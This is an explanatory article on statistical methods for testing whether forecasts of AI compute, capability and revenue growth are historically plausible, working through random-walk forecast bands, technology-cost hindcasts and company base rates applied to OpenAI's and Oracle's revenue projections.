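# Statistical tests of whether projected growth in AI compute and revenue is historically plausible

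## How a growth forecast is tested against the past

Companies and forecasters often project growth in AI computing power, capabilities, or revenue that few earlier cases match. One way to check such a projection is to build a statistical model of past growth, called the null model, and see whether the projection falls inside the model's band. The band is the range in which the model puts a future value with a stated probability, usually 95%. A finding that the projection lies outside the band is called a flag.

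How plausible a forecast looks can depend heavily on the choice of null model, as a projection by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows. In autumn 2025 the company projected revenue of $100 billion for 2028, up from an expected $13 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Reaching that figure requires revenue to slightly less than double every year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing much faster, about 3.2-fold a year since the end of 2023 by the estimate in Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), and three more years at that pace would have taken it past $400 billion. The projection therefore looks cautious compared with OpenAI's own record but extreme compared with that of other companies. Epoch AI could find no US company that had grown from around $10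 billion to $100 billion in three years, and the fastest took seven. OpenAI has since raised its projection, and by December 2026 it expected $105 billion as early as 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

### The five steps

Whatever the projection, the test runs in the same order.

1. Choose the series. It should measure the same thing as the forecast, over the same kind of period.
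2. Choose the null model, which means deciding whose past counts and what form growth takes.
3. Estimate the model's parameters from the data.
4. Derive the distribution of future values from the model, or simulate it.
5. See where the forecast falls in that distribution.

The OpenAI case has a problem at step 1 because the $100 billion is revenue over a whole year, while the 3.2-fold trend comes from the company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The two measures differ when sales are growing quickly.

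For step 2 the simplest serious candidate is a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied it to the costs of 53 technologies. If y(t) is the logarithm of the series in year t, the model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, the average log growth per year, and n(t) is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks is the volatility. Carried forward T years, the model gives today's value, plus T times the drift, plus the sum of all the shocks on the way. Nothing undoes a shock, so one very good year raises every later year too, and the range of possible outcomes widens the further ahead one looks.

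Step 3 then involves only two numbers, drift and volatility. For step 4, if the shocks follow a normal distribution, so does the future value of y, and the analyst can calculate the answer directly. With a more complicated model, simulation is easier. The analyst draws a random shock for each year, adds up the yearly changes to get a path, repeats this thousands of times, and counts the outcomes.

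That count gives the p-value, the probability under the null model of an outcome at least as extreme as the forecast. If 12 of 1,000 simulated paths end at or above the forecast, the one-sided p-value is 0.012. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. A 2013 forecast that the price would not fall by 2030 would therefore have had a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. That forecast would have been just inside a two-sided 95% band, which leaves 2.5% in each tail.

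The p-value of 5% is the share of the model's possible futures in which solar panels do not get cheaper. It equals the actual chance of that outcome only if the model is right about how prices move.

### Why the arithmetic uses logarithms

Log growth is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one period's value to the previous period's. A doubling is 0.69 and a tripling is about 1.10. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a doubling followed by a tripling is the sum of the two, 1.79. OpenAI's projection needed log growth of about 0.68 a year, while its recent trend was 1.16.

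Logarithms also put shocks on a common scale. A $1 billion surprise is 50% of revenue for a company with $2 billion and 1% for one with $100 billion, but a 10% surprise is comparable at both sizes. A model in plain dollars would need a new volatility every year as the company grew, and it could predict negative revenue. The drawback is that a band that is symmetrical in logarithms becomes lopsided when converted back into multiples, with more room above the median than below it.

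### An invented case

Suppose a series has a drift of 0.30 a year and a volatility of 0.10, both known exactly. Over three years the expected log growth is 0.90, so the median outcome is about 2.5 times the starting value. Independent shocks partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of time and reaches 0.10 × √3, or 0.173, after three years. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the middle, from 0.56 to 1.24 in logarithms, or from about 1.75 to 3.45 times the starting value.

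A forecast of a 3-fold rise in the third year has a logarithm of 1.10, which is 1.15 standard deviations above the middle of the null model's distribution. About one in eight outcomes under that model is at least as high, so the test does not flag the forecast. A 5-fold rise has a logarithm of 1.61, which is 4.1 standard deviations above the middle. Its one-sided p-value is about 0.00002, so the test flags it.

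The 5-fold forecast fails so badly because the volatility is small. With a volatility of 0.30 and the same drift, the band would run from about 0.9-fold to 6.8-fold and the forecast would pass, with a p-value near 0.09. In practice, analysts have to estimate the volatility, and for AI series they often have only a handful of data points.

### One date or a whole path

The band from 1.75 to 3.45 applies only to the third year. Many projections, including OpenAI's, give a figure for every year along the way, and it is harder to contain all the figures in a sequence than a single figure. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) calls such a sequence a path forecast and defines a joint prediction region as one that contains the entire true sequence with a stated probability.

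In the invented case, each of the three yearly bands holds 95% of outcomes for its own year, but about 11% of paths leave at least one band. An analyst who flags every such path will therefore raise more than twice as many false alarms as intended. The Bonferroni correction, a common fix, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the dates. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that this makes the region too wide, particularly when the intervals are correlated, as they are in a time series. A path that is high in year two will probably still be high in year three, so misses in those years tend to occur together, but the correction counts them separately.

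Simulation gives a tighter band. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that finds each simulated path's largest departure from the centre at any date, measured in that date's standard deviations. The value that 95% of these largest departures stay below becomes the band's half-width at every date. In the invented case, the half-width is 2.29 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

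| Year | Median | 95% band, that date only | 95% band, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35-fold | 1.11 to 1.64 | 1.07 to 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.82-fold | 1.38 to 2.40 | 1.32 to 2.52 |
| 3 | 2.46-fold | 1.75 to 3.45 | 1.65 to 3.66 |

The Bonferroni band for year three would be a little wider still, from 1.62 to 3.72. The differences are modest over three years and grow with the number of dates.

Some questions, such as whether revenue will pass $100 billion at any time before 2029 or whether five years of sales will be enough to repay a loan, require simulated paths because the answers depend on how each year's result is related to the next. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that separate distributions for each date cannot answer such questions, since infinitely many models share the same yearly distributions but imply different answers. They also warn that a 95% band reflects the uncertainty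 inside the model, and real outcomes need not fall within it 95% of the time unless the model is correct. This applies to every band here.

### What the series measure

Forecasts about AI concern compute (computing resources), capability or revenue. The data for all three cover only a short period, and each can be measured in more than one way.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model. Epoch AI's list begins in 2010 with a small vision network that used 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since then. It estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This sixteen-year record is long for this subject, but most forecasts are about frontier language models, whose record covers only about six years. Epoch AI finds that their training compute grew 5-fold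 a year over that period.

Installed compute, the computing power of the chips in place, is usually estimated from chip sales. Epoch AI's sales estimates go back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, so the full set covers less than three years. Sales add to the installed stock but can grow at a different rate from it, and delivered chips may wait some time before a data centre switches them on. Measured growth also depends on the unit. Epoch AI reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power because the newer chips are faster. Some estimates express the stock as electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average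 consumption of New York City, before counting servers and buildings.

Capability has no natural unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures it by time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve to a model's success rate against those times, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%. The result is in minutes or hours, so the analyst can take logarithms as with compute. The series starts with models from 2019. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest time horizons as one of several indicators to watch together. They also point out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer measures progress, so no single benchmark can supply a long series.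 The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the record of frontier models goes back at least to GPT-4 in March 2023. Equal gains on this scale are meant to represent equal steps in capability, so the analyst models points gained per year without taking logarithms.

Revenue looks like the most reliable of the three, and booked revenue, the sales a company records over a period, mostly is, but its history is short. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, booked $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The three full years give only two annual growth rates, both around tenfold.

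Run rates are reported more often than booked revenue, but their definition varies more. The usual method multiplies one month's revenue by 12. Anthropic's formula, which Willison (2026) quotes from Reuters Breakingviews, multiplies 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions times 12. Because a run rate is based on the latest month, it is higher than booked revenue whenever sales are rising. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI booked $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, while its run rate for September was almost $50 billion.

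OpenAI told investors its revenue run rate was $50 billion, but reports in late September had put it near $70 billion. The gap arose mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting, which includes sales through cloud partners that OpenAI leaves out, according to a Reuters source cited in *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (The Irish Times, 2026). *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) relays another account, in which the higher number began as one investor's estimate. OpenAI started 2026 at $20 billion, so reaching $50 billion in nine months is growth of 3.4-fold a year. Using $70 billion instead gives 5.3-fold, but much of the difference comes from a change of definition. Epoch AI's run-rate series for OpenAI, which it assembles from company statements and press reports, begins in March 2023, and later reports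 extend it to about three and a half years.

### Four views of the null model

There are four views on how to test a growth forecast. The first is that the null model should assume growth continues at the series' historical drift and volatility. The second is that it should be based on other companies, using how often firms of a similar size have grown as fast as the forecast requires. The third is that a forecast is implausible if it needs more capital, chips or electricity than suppliers could provide in time. The fourth is that the test should use models in which growth speeds up or levels off, rather than continuing at a steady pace.

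## Judging a forecast by the series' own past

The most direct null model for a growth forecast comes from the series' own history. The argument for using it is that growth trends tend to last, often for decades. Farmer and Lafond give the example of solar panels, whose inflation-adjusted price per watt fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal rose and fell by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend. The engineering behind both changed many times, but each price broadly kept to its pattern.

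Nothing guarantees that a trend will continue, so Farmer and Lafond measure how wrong trend forecasts have been in the past and build the forecast bands from those errors. Some of their series changed trend partway through, and the measured errors include those cases. Expert opinion seldom comes with a comparable record, and where one exists it can be poor. For example, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

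Support for the method has grown since. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that researchers have tested two simple rules on about 60 technologies. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The other is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Both forecast better than several alternatives.

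### Two models of a steady trend

The familiar way to extrapolate is to plot the logarithms and fit a straight line through them. This amounts to assuming a trend-stationary model:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here e(t) is the distance from the line in year t, and the distances in different years are independent. The random walk with drift, written out from the same starting point, is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

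The trend-stationary model contains only the current year's shock, while the random walk contains every shock since the start.

The invented series from the previous section has a drift of 0.30 and a volatility of 0.10. If it has been on its trend line and then grows by 0.50 in one year, the extra 0.20 is temporary under the trend-stationary model. Expected growth the following year is only 0.10, which would bring the series back to its line. Under the random walk, expected growth the following year is still 0.30, so the series is expected to stay 0.20 above its old path permanently.

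Forecast errors differ for the same reason. If an analyst knows the trend line exactly, a trend-stationary forecast misses only by the shock in the target year, so it is as accurate ten years ahead as one year ahead. If each year's shock has a standard deviation of 0.10, the ten-year error also has a standard deviation of 0.10 in the trend-stationary model. Under the random walk, ten years of shocks add up to a standard deviation of 0.10 × √10, or 0.32. The top of the 95% band for year ten is about 22% above the median in the trend-stationary model and 86% above it in the random walk. A trend-stationary null model will therefore flag many long-range forecasts that a random walk would not.

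In practice the analyst has to estimate the slope, and any mistake in it adds more to the forecast error the further ahead the forecast reaches, whichever model is right. If the analyst knew every parameter, errors would grow with the horizon only under the random walk.

Statistical tests can distinguish a random walk from a trend-stationary model, but most technology series are too short for the tests to work. Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk mainly because it forecast better. Nagy and colleagues had fitted trend-stationary models to similar data in 2013, and those models' short-term forecasts were less accurate on average.

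Some series fall between the two. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) models the prices of oil, coal and gas as close to a random walk for about a decade but returning towards an average over longer periods. In the model, the expected price moves a fixed share of the way back to the average each year. Baumgärtner and Farmer find a similar pattern in what countries pay for solar and wind installations, excluding the panels and turbines. A country's costs move back towards the world average over about five to seven years.

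### Where forecast errors come from

An analyst using the random walk has to estimate the drift and volatility from the data, and Farmer and Lafond's main result is a formula for how much error this adds. Call the number of past growth rates m and the number of years ahead τ. The estimated drift, μ̂, is the average of the m growth rates. This equals total log growth over the period divided by m, so only the first and last values of the series affect it.

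The central forecast is

forecast = y(t) + τμ̂

The actual outcome will be

y(t+τ) = y(t) + τμ + (the sum of the next τ shocks)

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the next τ shocks)

The error therefore consists of the mistake in the drift, repeated every year, plus the shocks that accumulate along the way.

To find the size of each part, let K be the volatility, so that each growth rate has variance K². The average of m independent growth rates has variance K²/m. Multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the drift mistake contributes K²τ²/m. The τ future shocks contribute τK². Past shocks caused the drift mistake, and they are independent of future shocks, so the two variances add:

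variance of the error = K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m

With five past growth rates, A builds up as follows.

| Years ahead | From future shocks | From the drift mistake | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Uncertainty about the drift and future random shocks contribute equally to the forecast's error variance when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. Over longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift contributes more.

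The analyst does not know K either, and has to estimate it from how far the same m growth rates spread around their average. With few growth rates, the estimate K̂ can easily come out much too small, which makes the band too narrow. The standard remedy is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. The complete result is

error ÷ (K̂ × √A) follows a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom

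Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. There are m − 1 because estimating the drift uses up one of the m growth rates. With five growth rates, a 95% band has to extend 2.78 estimated standard deviations on either side of the middle, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

The formula is testable because the same t distribution applies to every technology. The estimated volatility was 0.05 a year for the cost of beer in Japan and 0.83 for the cost of DNA sequencing, so their raw errors are not comparable. Dividing each error by K̂√A makes them comparable. Most of the series cover only 15 or 20 years, too few to test a band on one series alone, but together they provide thousands of errors.

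### When good years follow good years

The derivation assumes that shocks are independent, but in many of the technology series, a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Part of this pattern may come from how the data are recorded, since averaging prices over each year makes successive changes correlated even when the underlying price follows a random walk.

Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

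n(t) = v(t) + θv(t−1)

The v terms are independent shocks, and θ sets how much carries over. At θ = 0.63, the value that turned out to fit their data, the correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.45. Working through the same subtraction as before, with this new form of shock, replaces A with A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Setting θ to zero gives A again. For a long series and a distant horizon, the correction roughly multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63 that factor is 1.9, which makes the band about 38% wider on a log scale.

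The correction can decide whether a forecast is flagged. Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, using 33 past growth rates, a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With the correction, the standard deviation of the log price 17 years ahead is 1.03. Without it, the standard deviation is 0.76 and the chance falls to just over 1%, so a forecast of no progress would fail a two-sided 95% test that it passes with the correction.

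### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household goods and foods. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost. For each of the other 53, they went back to every possible date in the series, estimated the drift and volatility from the five growth rates before it, and forecast every later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts. Five growth rates is a very small sample, but a short window left more years to forecast.

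Checking those errors against the formula is difficult for three reasons. Forecasts made in neighbouring years use mostly the same data and predict many of the same years, so their errors are far from independent. The formula with θ is approximate, and it is inaccurate for windows as short as five years. Even a perfect model would not match a finite set of data exactly.

Farmer and Lafond handled all three problems by simulating the whole exercise, a technique known as surrogate data. It works like this:

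1. For each technology, generate an artificial cost history of the same length, using that technology's drift and volatility and a chosen value of θ.
2. Make the same hindcasts on the artificial data, estimating the drift and volatility afresh each time.
3. Average the squared errors at each horizon, after dividing each error by its estimated volatility.
4. Repeat with new random shocks many times, and record the range of averages.

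This range shows the errors the test would produce if the model were true. If the actual errors fall outside it, the analyst rejects that version of the model.

The version with independent shocks predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, a gap far too big to be chance. With θ = 0.25, roughly the average of the estimates from individual series, the predicted errors were still too small for the first six years. A value of 0.63 gave a good match at nearly all horizons up to 20 years, though the real errors one year ahead were at the edge of the simulated range. The distribution of errors was also close to the predicted t distribution. Between 16% and 21% of the artificial datasets differed from it by more than the real data did, depending on how Farmer and Lafond measured the difference.

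They then lengthened the window from 4 growth rates to 16. Forecast errors shrank about as much as expected if each technology's drift and volatility were constant. If trends had changed often and sharply, the older data would have helped less.

These results are good evidence for the size of the bands but weaker evidence for the model behind them. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the hindcast errors, so the match is not an independent test of that value, although a single value had to fit 20 horizons at once. The individual series also suggest a much lower θ. The higher value may be compensating for something the model leaves out, such as a slowly changing drift. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

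The choice of technologies is another weakness. The filter removed 13 of them based on each series' full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The hindcasts therefore show how the method performs on technologies that kept improving. Even among these, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few series are long enough to test that properly.

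### Using production instead of time

A trend in time takes no account of how much anyone builds. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the method to Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, by relating each year's change in cost to that year's growth in cumulative production:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

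Here y is the logarithm of cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production, and η is a random shock. The exponent ω is negative when higher cumulative production is associated with lower costs. For solar panels it was −0.38, so the price fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

The forecast error again has two parts, one from the estimate of ω and one from future shocks. With σ² for the variance of the shocks, the error's variance is

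σ² × [τ + (total future growth in x)² ÷ (sum of squared past growth rates of x)]

If cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate, the second term becomes τ²/m and the bracket equals A again. If the log of cumulative production grows twice as fast in the future as it did in the past, that term is four times as large. The band is therefore wider when a forecast depends on cumulative production growing faster than it has before.

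Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts on 51 technologies. They used the actual figures for later production, so the test covered only the link between production and cost. The errors were consistent with the model, but the experience curve was only slightly more accurate than the simple time trend.

Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years. When production grows by about 10% a year, the volatility of the total is a little over a fifth of the volatility of production. Cumulative production then looks much like an exponential trend in time, so the two methods give nearly the same answer. For solar panels, both methods give a fall of about 0.121 a year in logarithms.

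Lafond and colleagues also used a much smaller carry-over between years, 0.19 instead of 0.63. They averaged the estimates for individual technologies, leaving out nine extreme values. When they tried to match the hindcast errors instead, the results suggested a value nearer 0.4, but this changed with the window and the horizon. At long horizons, a carry-over of 0.19 multiplies the variance by about 1.4 instead of 1.9, so bands from the two papers can differ noticeably in width even for the same data.

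They warn that good results on this sample may not carry over to a technology picked at random. The series came from earlier publications on experience curves, and researchers are more likely to have published a curve for a technology that followed one.

### Flagging other people's forecasts

Before using these bands to question other modellers' projections, Way and colleagues tested the experience-curve method on past data for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% bands. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the series was short and volatile, but the bands were correspondingly wide. Solar and wind had also been in the earlier hindcasts, so this was only partly a new test.

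Integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate, inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, that is a drop of about 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection and less than 46% in the most optimistic.

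Newer projections have the same tendency. Way and colleagues compare the costs in the IPCC database's models with their own probabilistic forecasts and conclude that the models' costs are so high that they are "extremely unlikely". This effectively flags the projections as implausible, although Way and colleagues do not give a p-value for each one. The comparison is also inexact because the models assume different amounts of new solar and wind capacity. But the gap remained even when Way and colleagues assumed that renewable energy would expand very slowly.

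Part of the explanation is that modellers added limits by hand. Many of the models included a floor on the cost of solar power, and actual costs have since fallen below several of those floors. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for such floors and left them out.

In this case, the cautious forecasts were the doubtful ones. When a series has been changing rapidly for a long time, a forecast that the change will soon slow down also needs evidence.

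Even a long record can produce a wide forecast band. In Way and colleagues' scenario of rapid renewable growth, the 95% band for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

### From costs to quantities

Nearly all of this evidence concerns costs, while most AI forecasts concern quantities such as computing power and revenue. Farmer and Lafond also examined production figures, which they thought were more likely than costs to depart systematically from exponential growth. Solar energy use grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. At that rate, solar would rise from 0.22% of the world's primary energy to 20% by 2027. They presented this only as an extrapolation, without error bars, because they had no tested method for estimating the uncertainty in production forecasts. They also noted that a forecast for nuclear power based on its growth up to 1980 would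 have been far more optimistic than one made in 2015.

A quantity can also have an upper limit. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind, at their current growth rates, would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth will have to slow before then. A random walk with a constant drift has no such limit, so the upper part of its band can include physically impossible outcomes.

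Baumgärtner and Farmer's work on wind costs shows a further problem with extrapolating a total, which is that its drift can change even when the trend in every part is steady. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, and the overall decline slows. They forecast a cost of about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35. The opposite happens when a total is growing, as a company's revenue might be. If each part keeps its own growth rate, the fastest-growing part makes up more of the total over time, and the total grows faster.

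### The band for OpenAI

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the company's annual recurring revenue (a form of run rate) at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News and PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. The worked example below applies Farmer and Lafond's formula to these figures and is not a published estimate. It treats them as year-end values, takes the last as exactly $20 billion, and assumes independent shocks.

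The two growth rates are ln(6/2) = 1.10 and ln(20/6) = 1.20. Their average gives a drift of 1.15 a year, and their spread gives a volatility of 0.075. For the end of 2028, three years ahead, the calculation is:

- Median: $20 billion × e^(3 × 1.15), or about $630 billion.
- A = 3 + 3²/2 = 7.5, so the estimated standard deviation of the error is 0.075 × √7.5, or about 0.204.
- With m − 1 = 1 degree of freedom, a 95% band extends 12.7 of these standard deviations either side of the middle, or 2.59 in logarithms.
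- Band: from about $47 billion to $8.5 trillion.

OpenAI's projection of $100 billion for 2028 is inside the band, so the test does not flag it. The projection is well below the median, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.035, so if the test gives any reason for doubt, it is that the projection may be too low.

Hardly any forecast would fall outside the band, which runs from 1.33-fold to 7.5-fold growth a year. The band's lower end is below the run rate of almost $50 billion that OpenAI had already reached in September 2026, and its upper end is more than 400 times the 2025 figure.

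The $100 billion is annual revenue, not a run rate, but converting it does not change the conclusion. If sales grew steadily during 2028 at the pace the projection implies, the year-end run rate would be about $138 billion, a little further inside the band.

The band is so wide because volatility can barely be estimated from two growth rates. Rounding alone can change the estimate of 0.075 a great deal, although it looks precise because OpenAI's growth happened to be similar in both years. If the 2025 figure were $21 billion instead of $20 billion, the estimate would be 0.109. Among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, volatility was higher where progress was faster, at roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. On that line, a drift of 1.15 would correspond to a volatility of about 0.9, 12 times the OpenAI estimate, but the relationship was found in costs and may not hold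 for revenue.

The example also uses less data than anyone has tested the formula on. Farmer and Lafond used at least four growth rates, because the t distribution has infinite variance with three and no mean with two. The formula still produces a band, but the 6,391 hindcasts don't show how often a band built on so little data would contain the outcome.

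## Judging a forecast by what other companies have done

OpenAI's own revenue history gave a band so wide that almost no forecast could fall outside it. The second view instead bases its null model on other companies, which provide far more data. More than 2,000 US companies have at some point had sales about as large as OpenAI's in 2024, and their accounts show how fast they grew afterwards.

A young company's record is also likely to make its prospects look better than they are. Analysts tend to examine growth forecasts for companies that have recently grown very fast, and such companies have usually had some luck. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) illustrates the problem with a student who knows 80 of 100 facts. A teacher tests the student on 20 of the 100, chosen at random, and the student scores 90%. The best guess for the next test is 80%, because the lucky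 choice of questions will probably not recur. This is regression toward the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The inside view is a forecast built from the details of a case, and the outside view is one built from the results of similar cases. In one experiment, private equity investors expected a return of almost 30% on a deal they were considering, but estimated that similar past deals had returned about 20% on average. When given the chance to revise, over 80% of those whose forecast was higher than their estimate for past deals lowered their forecast. The experiment did not show that the revised forecasts were more accurate.

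### Choosing the companies

A reference class is the set of past cases used for comparison, and a base rate is the share of those cases with a given outcome. Widening the class makes the frequencies more reliable but less relevant to the case at hand. Mauboussin and colleagues divide companies mainly by size. Their data cover the 1,000 companies with the world's highest stock market values in each year from 1950 to 2015. The table shows annual growth over five years, adjusted for inflation.

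| Starting sales (2015 dollars) | Mean growth | Standard deviation | Share growing over 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 16.8% | 21.8% | 7.2% |
| $325–700 million | 9.2% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| $2–3 billion | 6.2% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| $12–25 billion | 3.3% | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Very fast growth is fairly common among the smallest companies in the sample and almost unknown among the largest. The figures include only companies that lasted the full five years, which probably makes growth look slightly faster than it was.

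Mauboussin and colleagues used the same data to check Elon Musk's February 2015 goal of increasing Tesla's sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion. No company in the data that started with sales of $4.5–7 billion had grown by even 35% a year for that long.

### The tests of OpenAI and Oracle

Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, applied the method to AI. In autumn 2025 OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion in 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, which requires growth of 108% a year for five years. They compared this with US public companies that had started with sales of $2–5 billion in 2024 dollars. Between 1950 and 2024 there were 18,897 five-year periods that began in that range. Average growth was 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6%, so the projection's distance from the average is

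(108 − 7.0) ÷ 10.6 = 9.5 standard deviations

No company in the class had grown that fast. If growth followed a normal distribution, the 95% band would run from about −14% to 28% a year, which would put OpenAI's 2029 revenue between $1.8 billion and $12.6 billion. OpenAI expected $13 billion in 2025, already above the top of that revenue range.

Mauboussin and Callahan therefore ran a second test that started from 2025. OpenAI had also projected revenue of $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 72.7% a year from $13 billion. No company grew that fast in any of the nearly 3,700 five-year periods that began with sales of $10–15 billion. They then included every company with sales of at least $6.5 billion, and again found no growth that fast in more than 16,400 periods. By February 2026 OpenAI was projecting more than $280 billion for 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue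 will top $280 billion in 2030*), which requires about 85% a year from the same starting point.

The third test concerned Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing power. Oracle forecast that revenue from its cloud business would rise from $10 billion in the year to May 2025 to $166 billion in the year to May 2030, or 75% a year. Among companies with starting revenue of $8–12 billion, growth averaged 5.7% a year over 4,385 periods, with a standard deviation of 9.6%. Oracle's forecast is 7.2 standard deviations above that average, and no company with sales of $5.6 billion or more had matched it.

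Both companies need large new data centres to meet their forecasts, so Mauboussin and Callahan also give a base rate for big construction projects. In a database of 16,000 projects compiled by the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg, 47.9% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. The projects range from tunnels to an opera house. Modular designs, which data-centre builders are beginning to use, tend to do better than one-off designs.

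### The nearest precedents

OpenAI planned to grow its revenue 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, reaching about $100 billion. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for companies that had grown this way. He found seven US companies in the past fifty years whose revenue had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median growth during those years was 1.3-fold a year.

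Burnham had no comprehensive database of company revenue. He relied largely on asking three AI models for examples and checked some of the answers by hand, so he may have missed a company. Mauboussin and Callahan used a full database and found no match among US public companies, which makes an important omission less likely.

Nvidia, which designs AI chips, is the most encouraging precedent for OpenAI. Almost all its growth came in two years, when revenue slightly more than doubled each year from about $28 billion. OpenAI's plan for 2026 and 2027 required 4.6-fold growth, about the same as Nvidia achieved, starting from less than half as much revenue. Epoch AI found one company outside the United States that came close. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, grew from $10 billion in 2019 to $100 billion in 2024, measured in 2024 dollars. That is about 58% a year for five years, compared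 with the 72.7% a year that OpenAI needed to reach $200 billion.

A single year of very fast growth is weaker evidence. Only two other companies in the search had more than doubled their revenue in a year when starting from above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences did so in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy did so in 2022 when natural gas prices jumped. Revenue at both companies levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

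### How improbable is 9.5 standard deviations?

Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least 9.5 standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²¹. No real company's growth is that improbable, so the figure is mainly evidence that the normal distribution is wrong this far from the mean. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledge that real growth rates have fatter tails. For example, about 0.1% of companies grew by 55–60% a year, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about 3 in a million in that range.

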